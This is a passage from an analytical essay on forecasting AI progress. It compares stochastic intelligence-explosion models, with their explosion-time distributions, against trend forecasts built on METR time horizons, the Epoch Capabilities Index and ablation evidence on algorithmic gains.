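A prediction of infinite progress is a sign that the equation has stopped describing reality. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes progress will become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Li and colleagues cite a precedent from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

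The equation could still be useful well before T*. Ord argues that such a curve might fit for only a short time yet cover many orders of magnitude of capability, because so much of the rise happens near the end. Someone forecasting when AI will cross a particular threshold needs the equation to hold only up to that point.

Several other models have a threshold at or near the same place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the condition r > 1 for a fixed stock of computing hardware and uses Davidson's name for the result, a "software-only singularity". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI efficiency and AI capability as separate quantities, and also finds an explosion if and only if a suitably defined measure of returns exceeds 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues,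 2026) adds feedback between research sectors and from economic output to research spending. In its model, growth explodes if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

The models share much of the same economic theory, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Models that share a condition for an explosion can also give different dates for it, as the difference between 17 months and six years shows.

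### Making the improvements random

The feedback equation treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random, while keeping the rule that better software brings faster progress. Their process repeats three steps:

1. When capability is A, the next improvement arrives after an exponential wait with rate κA^ε, where κ is a constant.
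2. The improvement multiplies capability by 1 + H, where H is a random positive number drawn independently each time. An H of 0.1 is a 10 per cent improvement.
3. The arrival rate rises to match the new capability, and the next wait begins.

Li and colleagues call this a Good process, after I. J. Good. The steady-rate model is the special case ε = 0, in which the arrival rate stays at κ and log capability is a compound Poisson process. When ε is positive, the improvements no longer form a Poisson process, because each one changes the rate at which later ones arrive. The wait for each improvement is still memoryless, because the rate changes only when an improvement arrives.

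The mathematics is simplest if all improvements have the same size h. Each one then multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε, and so shortens the average wait by a constant factor

q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

If the first wait averages w, the later ones average wq, wq², wq³ and so on. The explosion time, written ζ (zeta), is the total of all the waits:

ζ = w × (e₀ + q e₁ + q² e₂ + q³ e₃ + …)

where each e is an independent exponential random number with a mean of 1. This is a geometrically weighted sum: every wait is equally random in relative terms, but later ones count for less and less. Suppose each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With ε = 0.39, the next three average 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The twentieth takes less than a day.

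### Why chance does not move the threshold

Li and colleagues prove that in their model an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. This holds even when r is very close to 1, so chance can't produce an explosion through a lucky run of improvements just below the threshold or prevent one through an unlucky run just above it.

When r is above 1, the average wait shrinks by a constant factor with each improvement, so the averages add up to a finite total even over infinitely many improvements. A total wait with a finite average is finite with probability 1. Unusually long waits can therefore delay the explosion by any amount, but the probability that they prevent it is zero.

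When r equals 1, every wait has the same average length, so infinitely many waits take an infinite time in total. A lucky run of short waits raises capability but doesn't shorten the waits that follow, so the luck would have to continue forever to keep the total finite. When r is below 1, a lucky run lengthens the later waits, because it uses up the easier ideas faster than it adds useful labour.

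The proof works for any distribution of improvement sizes, as long as the sizes are positive and independent. It doesn't cover setbacks that reduce capability or returns that change over time.

Each improvement can speed up the next without capability ever reaching infinity. Ord shows that progress in discrete steps reaches infinity in a finite time only if the waits add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit. The equation dA/dt = A log A, where A is capability, fails this test. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, but only in proportion to the logarithm of capability. If progress is divided into equal percentage improvements, their arrival rate rises in proportion to the number so far, and the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, measured in units of the first. The first million improvements take only about 14 times as long as the first, but the sum of the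 waits has no upper limit, so capability stays finite at any finite time. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the technological singularity, found this form more plausible than one that reaches infinity.

The conclusion that an explosion is certain above r = 1 therefore depends on assuming that the arrival rate keeps rising as a power of capability. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and Li and colleagues show that an arrival rate that levels off rules out an explosion. A fixed delay before each improvement starts to help with research also rules one out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay and also has a threshold at 1, but above it the feedback amplifies small gains in capability without necessarily producing unlimited growth.

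### How uncertain the explosion time is

The mean and variance of the explosion time follow from adding up the waits, as for the Erlang distribution, but both totals are now geometric series:

mean = w / (1 − q)

variance = w² / (1 − q²)

coefficient of variation = √((1 − q) / (1 + q))

For improvements that double capability, q is 0.763. The mean explosion time is 4.5/(1 − q), or 19 months, and the standard deviation is 7 months, which is 37 per cent of the mean.

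At a steady rate, the relative uncertainty in the total waiting time becomes negligible when the number of improvements is very large. An explosion consists of infinitely many improvements, but its timing remains uncertain because the first few waits make up most of the total. With doubling-sized improvements, the first three waits account for 56 per cent of the mean and 80 per cent of the variance. Relative to its mean, the explosion time is about as uncertain as the arrival time of the seventh improvement at a steady rate. As Li and colleagues observe, an explosion can be very late simply because the first improvement is slow to arrive.

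The size of improvements therefore has a large effect on the spread of dates. The table gives results from Li and colleagues for four improvement sizes, all with ε = 0.39 and the same initial pace, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The average waits for the first improvement follow from their formula.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Average first wait | Mean explosion time | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
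|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 months | 17.9 months | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 months | 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 months | 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 months | 57.0 months | 20% |

With 1 per cent improvements, the random model gives almost the same result as the smooth equation's 16.65 months. With tenfold improvements (900 per cent), the central 90 per cent of the distribution runs from seven months to nearly five years. These ranges assume that ε is known exactly, and uncertainty about its value would widen them.

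### Why large improvements bring both earlier and later dates

Further down the table, an explosion within a year becomes more likely even though the average date gets later, and these two effects have different causes.

The average gets later as improvements get larger because small improvements start to speed up research almost immediately. In the 1 per cent case, the first improvement arrives after about two days, and each one slightly raises the rate of the next. Capability reaches ten times its starting level after 9.9 months on average. In the tenfold case, the arrival rate stays at its initial value until the first improvement arrives, which takes 15 months on average. By then, a process of small steps would usually have been accelerating for more than a year.

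Tenfold improvements make an early explosion more likely because one short wait is enough to cause it. After the first tenfold improvement, the second takes 6.1 months on average and the third 2.5 months. If the first arrives in three months instead of the average 15, the explosion comes a year earlier, and there is an 18 per cent chance of the first arriving that soon. For 1 per cent improvements to produce an equally early explosion, hundreds of independent waits would all have to be much shorter than average. The upper tail is long for the same reason, since there is a 13 per cent chance that the first tenfold improvement takes more than two and a half years.

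However, the extra early dates depend on which measure of growth the four rows share. Li and colleagues gave each row the same initial growth in the logarithm of capability, so a tenfold improvement counts as 3.3 doublings and arrives 3.3 times less often than a doubling. They also describe an alternative, matching the average growth in capability itself. A tenfold improvement adds nine times the current level, while a doubling adds only the current level, so tenfold improvements would then have to arrive nine times less often than doublings.

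Under this alternative, all the dates in the tenfold row are multiplied by 3.9, which moves the 5th percentile from 6.9 to 27 months and the mean to more than eight years. Large improvements would then bring later dates and no additional early ones. The logarithmic version is probably the better choice, because forecasters usually describe AI progress by its doubling time, which measures growth on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient of variation is the same under both versions, so the result that large improvements make the date less certain is more robust than the result that they make an early explosion more likely.

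### When improvements differ in size

Li and colleagues also derive the explosion time for improvements of unequal size. The formula is unusually simple for one family of sizes, the Lomax distribution, in which the chance of an improvement larger than x is

P(H > x) = (1 + x)^(−a)

This is the same as saying that the factor 1 + H has a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, as it does in Kortum's model. The explosion time then has a Gamma distribution with

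mean = w × (a/ε + 1)

variance = w² × (a/ε + 1)

and a coefficient of variation of 1/√(a/ε + 1). A higher tail exponent makes the date more predictable.

Li and colleagues simulated 1,400 histories with ε = 0.39 and a tail exponent of 2.34. These values make a/ε equal to 6, and the average first wait is 2.8 months at the same initial pace as in the table. The mean explosion time is 19.4 months, with a 5th percentile of 9 months and a 95th of 33 months.

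Half of the improvements in this example raise capability by less than 35 per cent, but the explosion time is about as uncertain as when every improvement doubles capability, because an occasional very large improvement can shorten all later waits at once. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given initial arrival rate and mean explosion time, relative uncertainty is lowest when all improvements are the same size. In this example, equal sizes would reduce it from 38 to 28 per cent.

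When a/ε is a whole number, the Gamma distribution is also an Erlang distribution. The explosion time in the example has the same distribution as the wait for seven improvements that arrive at a steady rate of one every 2.8 months. A forecaster who expects feedback and another who expects seven more breakthroughs at a steady pace could therefore publish the same probability for every date. Only the first would expect the gaps between improvements to shrink.

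### From an explosion to a superhuman threshold

A superhuman threshold lies at some finite level of capability, so AI would cross it before the explosion time. If the threshold is m doublings away and each improvement doubles capability, the mean crossing time is the sum of the first m average waits:

mean crossing time = w × (1 − q^m) / (1 − q)

Chan and colleagues made this calculation for nine doublings and got about 17 months. Li and colleagues show that this figure, 17.3 months before rounding, is the mean of a random crossing time. The table compares it with the results for other thresholds and for the steady-rate model.

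| Doublings to the threshold | Mean crossing time at a steady rate | Mean crossing time with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 13.5 months | 10.6 months |
| 9 | 40.5 months | 17.3 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 18.9 months |
| No limit | never | 19.0 months |

Feedback hardly matters for a threshold one or two doublings away, because it hasn't had time to build up, but for distant thresholds it matters more than anything else in the calculation. Feedback also makes the exact position of the threshold less important. If one forecaster thinks superhuman AI is nine doublings away and another thinks it is twenty, their average dates differ by more than four years at a steady rate but by less than seven weeks with feedback.

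The uncertainty from random arrivals is harder to remove. For nine doublings, feedback roughly halves the standard deviation, from 13.5 months at a steady rate to 6.9 months. But it reduces the mean by even more, so the standard deviation rises from 33 to 40 per cent of the mean.

Chan and colleagues chose nine doublings because the growth rate would by then be more than ten times its starting value, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Nine doublings of software quality is not a threshold for superhuman AI, so forecasting superhuman AI would also require estimating how many doublings away the chosen threshold is.

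For AI research, the number may be close to zero, because the calculation begins when AI has fully automated that research, which probably requires systems at least as good as human experts at most of it. For other tasks, there may be no such number. Ord argues that AI might remain below human level in some fields even with unlimited computing efficiency, because recent progress has relied heavily on training against answers that a computer can check. Performance might level off where no program can reliably score a system's work.

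### What the dates assume

All the dates above are measured from the point when AI does all AI research, not from today. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that an explosion requires. A forecast from today would have to add the time until full automation, which is also uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. This is an estimate of how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training, mostly under human researchers. The first doubling might be much faster if full automation suddenly gave a company the equivalent of millions of researchers, or slower if computing power for experiments became the main constraint. All the times in the model are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so they would all double if it took nine months.

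Even with the pace fixed, "doubling time" can refer to the starting growth rate or to the actual length of the first doubling. In the smooth equation, a starting rate of one doubling per 4.5 months produces the first doubling in 3.9 months, because growth accelerates along the way. If the first doubling itself has to take 4.5 months, the explosion moves from 16.65 to 19 months.

The value of λ is also surprisingly high. Ord explains that economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β were low enough to keep r at 1.39, there would still be an explosion, but ε would fall to 0.28 and the smooth equation's date would move to about 23 months. The ratio r determines whether an explosion happens, but the date also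 depends on the difference between λ and β.

The model also assumes that ε stays constant, that improvements are always positive and that neither computing power nor data runs short. It requires a value for h, the size of an improvement, which Li and colleagues treat as a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart. Yet changing h from 1 to 900 per cent raises the chance of an explosion within a year from practically nothing to one in five. They say their numbers are illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts of AI development.

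## The trend view, in which measured curves are the better guide

A forecaster who extends a measured curve doesn't have to choose the size of an improvement, which is the least certain input to the random feedback model. The case for trend forecasts is that AI capability has followed simple curves for years, through many separate innovations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives the examples of pretraining on large amounts of data, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents and extra computation when answering. If advances like these, large and small, produced the curve, its slope already reflects their average rate and size, so the forecaster doesn't need to know either.

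This argument works best when there are many improvements, because luck then tends to average out. It also requires future improvements to keep coming much as past ones did. METR expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". METR uses this phrase to mean that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, no architectural breakthrough arrives, and AI companies find nothing new to spend resources on.

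### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, which may be much longer than the AI takes.

The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times, using the geometric mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29 per cent of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on expert estimates for those. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

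P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50 per cent time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50 per cent horizon and 25 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon. These figures imply a b of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed in 66 per cent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

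Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates h without using release dates, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

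### How far the measurements reach

The table gives some of the published 50 per cent horizons. METR changed its tasks and methods over this period, so the values are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
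| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week |

By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. The set METR (2026) released that January had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

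METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

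The longer tasks let METR measure leading models again on work that a computer can check, but they don't settle how good those models are at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster trying to date superhuman research may therefore have a good curve for coding but a poor one for choosing what to investigate.

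### Why the growth rate is firmer than the horizon

In a March research note, METR (2026) explained that the largest source of error in individual horizons is the choice of tasks, which often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve.

The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and a better performance can sometimes lower it. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can drop more steeply, so it reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the actual 12-hour estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few machine-learning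 research tasks.

Many such errors barely affect the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with uncertainty about human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is 2.3 times too high, correcting the error shifts the trend line without changing its slope, and the line crosses a given threshold only 1.2 doublings later, or about five months.

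An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, the longest tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR measured, and the measured doubling time would also be wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they found another reason not to treat every doubling as equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth since GPT-4 came in this easier range.

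The choice of starting date matters more than most of these corrections. METR's original estimate for the years since 2019 was a doubling every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for the period after 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that the faster pace might be temporary and return to seven months by the end of 2026, but the latest results show no such slowdown. Going from a working week to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the latest pace and more than three years at the original one.

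### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more subjects than METR's tasks do. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which "stitches" benchmarks together because a single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, B's two scores make it possible to compare the tests, and therefore to compare A with C.

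The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them all together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope a describes how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them using WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's published index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the numbers.

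On the paper's scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The rise was close to a straight line even though the method used no dates.

The result also supports METR's trend. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with a fitted line accounting for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Their formula converts growth of 0.55 units a year into a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months. The interval for yearly growth gives a range of 3.4 to 5 months.

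The index can still measure progress after all leading models pass a benchmark, provided that harder benchmarks are available. But the difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while every model fails it. The method also reduces each model to one number, even though a model can be well above the trend in one field and below it in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one using images.

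Neither measure is a natural scale of capability. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no available measure guarantees that each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does for temperature. Claims that progress is exponential or slowing therefore depend on the measure. A trend forecaster can reply that the goal is only to find when AI will pass a threshold, which can be expressed on the same scale as the curve. This works if the curve already reaches the threshold. If the curve has to be extended, a path that is straight on one scale may bend on another, so extending it on each scale can give different dates for the same threshold.

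### The AI Futures Model

A simple extension of METR's curve assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model to relax this assumption by following effective compute through three stages.

1. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecaster chooses the time horizon this would require and extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach it. Slower growth in chips or staff delays that point, while AI help with research brings it forward.
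2. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI research without people. Here the main question is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments.
3. The third stage follows AI from there to superintelligence, which the group defines as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress accelerates if better research taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and can otherwise fade until more compute is available.

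The model has 33 parameters. Evidence supports some of the values, and the forecasters guessed the rest. They run many simulations with different parameter values to produce a range of dates. The model's structure is similar to the feedback equation, but it starts before full automation and estimates how far away full automation is.

### METR's simpler model

The February 2026 METR note has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Software efficiency S grows according to

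dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where R is research output and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research output depends on human labour L, compute C and the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour; at 99 per cent, it gets a hundred times as much. Because α, the returns to labour, is small, METR's ranges for the parameters imply that this hundredfold increase would multiply research output by only 1.6 to 5. Growth in compute also raises output, and METR found that it mattered more than growth in labour.

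The last equation connects better AI to more automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. METR takes 1/v to lie between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from half the tasks to 99 per cent requires about 1,000 times more effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 240 million times more if it is 4.2. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, METR's starting pace, that would take 2.7 years at the low end of the range and 7.5 years at the high end.

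METR found that its model's result depended most on v and β. The model's assumptions are otherwise fairly cautious: AI never automates every task, there is no separate gain from superhuman research taste, and automated tasks can't substitute for the ones people still do. The median date for 99 per cent automation is still in 2032.

### Smooth paths with uncertain settings

In METR's simpler model, each simulation draws its parameters once and then follows a smooth path. Automation may be fast or slow throughout a simulation, but it can't speed up by chance for two years and then stall. The AI Futures Model also gets its range of dates from parameters that vary between simulations. The trends in time horizons and in the Epoch Capabilities Index are simpler still, since their uncertainty comes from the measurements and the fitted line.

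There are partial exceptions. One of the AI Futures forecasters moved the median later by hand and extended the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown model errors and data shortages. The adjustment could cover a missing breakthrough but doesn't model one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* treats reasoning as a separate technology with its own curve, but has no probability distribution for the next technology.

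These forecasts leave out the random arrival of improvements, which could matter a great deal. The table assumes a threshold four doublings away and METR's post-2023 doubling time of 129 days. The first row includes only the uncertainty in that rate. The other rows treat the rate as known and model improvements of equal size arriving as a Poisson process.

| What is uncertain | 95 per cent range for the crossing time |
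|---|---|
| Doubling time only | 14 to 21 months |
| Arrivals, with improvements of 10 per cent | 11 to 24 months |
| Arrivals, with improvements that double the horizon | 5 to 37 months |

Even when improvements are small, the randomness of their arrival produces a wider range of dates than uncertainty in the fitted rate does. The averaging argument therefore supports using the slope to estimate the expected date more strongly than it supports a narrow range around that date, since the timing of future improvements has not been averaged out.

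METR's original fit had an R² of 0.98, which is some evidence against a process with only a handful of large improvements, but almost none against random arrivals in general. A trend forecaster might argue that the curve has been too smooth for arrivals to matter much, but a random process with a steady rate also produces a good fit, because most of the variation comes from the long rise. If 12 equal improvements at random times had produced the whole curve, a straight line through the logarithm of capability would typically have an R² of about 0.94. With 40 improvements, it would be about 0.98.

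Forecasters can also widen their parameter ranges until the forecast dates are as spread out as those from an arrival model. Even then, better measurements can narrow the range for a parameter such as v over time, but they can't show when an unpredictable improvement will arrive.

### How much depends on the curvature

The AI Futures Model allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier or harder than the last. Its supporters have reason to expect doublings to get easier, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. The curve should therefore reach infinity at some finite date, which an exponential never does.

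Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. If we add up the times, as we did for the crossing time with feedback, ten doublings take 26 months if d is 0.9, 40 months if d is 1 and 64 months if d is 1.1. These cases are hard to distinguish using early measurements. After five doublings, the paths for 0.9 and 1 are less than four months apart, and overestimating a single horizon by a factor of two would cause an error of about that size.

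The note on METR's simpler model criticises the AI Futures Model on this point. Changing the corresponding parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the model's forecast for its Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine the parameter and prefers more direct estimates, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work. This is a good reason to distrust a precise date from the larger model, but the underlying uncertainty remains, because the simpler model needs a value for v and the effect of automation on real research is also hard to measure.

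### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

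METR had already warned against reading its horizons as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people timed on them lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

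If the ratio stayed at 33, internal work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest pace. The trend would still be useful after correcting for that delay. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem because real work would then have its own, slower trend. The evidence covers only June to October, which is too short a period to establish a growth rate. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI companies have focused their training.

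### The sigmoid dispute

An exponential and the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, look alike. METR decided against fitting a sigmoid because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted one to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which the curve should flatten.

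The disagreement came largely from how each side measured error. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold overestimate counts the same for every model. The sigmoid fit used squared errors in the horizon itself, so a twofold overestimate for GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much as one for GPT-4. The latest few models therefore largely determined the shape of the sigmoid.

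Results from later models mean that an inflection in June 2025 is no longer plausible. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models on either side of June 2025 were o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes, so an inflection then would imply a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that within six months. Opus 4.6 exceeded it even at the bottom of its 95 per cent interval, 5.3 hours, and its score on private tasks alone was about twice the ceiling.

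The paper's model with separate sigmoids for base models and reasoning remained plausible for longer. Its inflection point for reasoning is in June 2026, and it stays close to METR's original exponential until July, then flattens. METR's November results also count against this forecast, since they show horizons of about a week and no slowdown in doubling. The comparison is less exact because the tasks changed, and reasoning could still level off later.

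The paper also proves a more general result that the new data do not refute. If several technologies each follow a sigmoid, their contributions multiply together, and their inflection points are evenly spaced, then capability first grows exponentially, grows more slowly each time one of the technologies matures, and levels off after the last. Steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep replacing those that have matured. A forecaster who extends the curve therefore assumes that new technologies will keep arriving about as often as before, with effects about as large.

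## Whether progress comes in a few large improvements or many small ones

How much trend forecasts and arrival models differ depends on the size of improvements. At the same average pace, a few large improvements spread the possible dates much more widely than many small ones do.

A single number makes it possible to compare very different records of progress. If J₁, J₂ and so on are the sizes of successive improvements on a logarithmic scale, then

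effective number = (J₁ + J₂ + …)² / (J₁² + J₂² + …)

The compound Poisson formulas give an effective number of improvements, which is the number of equal improvements that would make the total gain just as uncertain if they arrived at random. Ten equal improvements count as ten, and the relative standard deviation of the total is 32 per cent. If one of the ten supplies half the gain and the other nine share the rest equally, they count as only 3.6, and the relative standard deviation rises to 53 per cent.

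### Ablation experiments on language models

The best controlled evidence comes from ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a training method and measure how much more computation the system needs to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments on training methods introduced in those years to find out which innovations the gain came from.

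The experiments started with a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and varied its components one at a time. These included the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, and the way the network represents word order. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for techniques outside the experiments still gave a total efficiency gain of less than 100-fold.

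Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computation. They then extended the fitted lines to 2023 computing budgets and got the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Efficiency multiplied by | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
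|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The effective number here is 1.8, so eleven years of algorithmic progress were about as uncertain as two large discoveries. This result depends on a long extrapolation from small models, but the two largest items still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the estimated difference between the two designs' scaling by 25 per cent. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data or many minor innovations might explain the difference, but even if tiny improvements explained all of it, the effective number would rise only to about 2.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also singles out the Transformer, and argues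 that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

The Transformer's advantage kept growing after 2017 as developers trained larger systems. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of that year. Steady growth in computing budgets could therefore make algorithmic progress look steady even if important discoveries are rare. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

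Algorithms were also only part of the progress. The computation used to train language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, twice the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. If that growth was perfectly smooth, the effective number for algorithms and computation together is about 16, which lowers the relative standard deviation from 75 to 25 per cent. This may be the main reason AI capability has followed fairly smooth curves even though one invention supplied most of the algorithmic gain.

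### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight identical chips. Its records log improvements as people made them, while the ablation study reconstructs them afterwards. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

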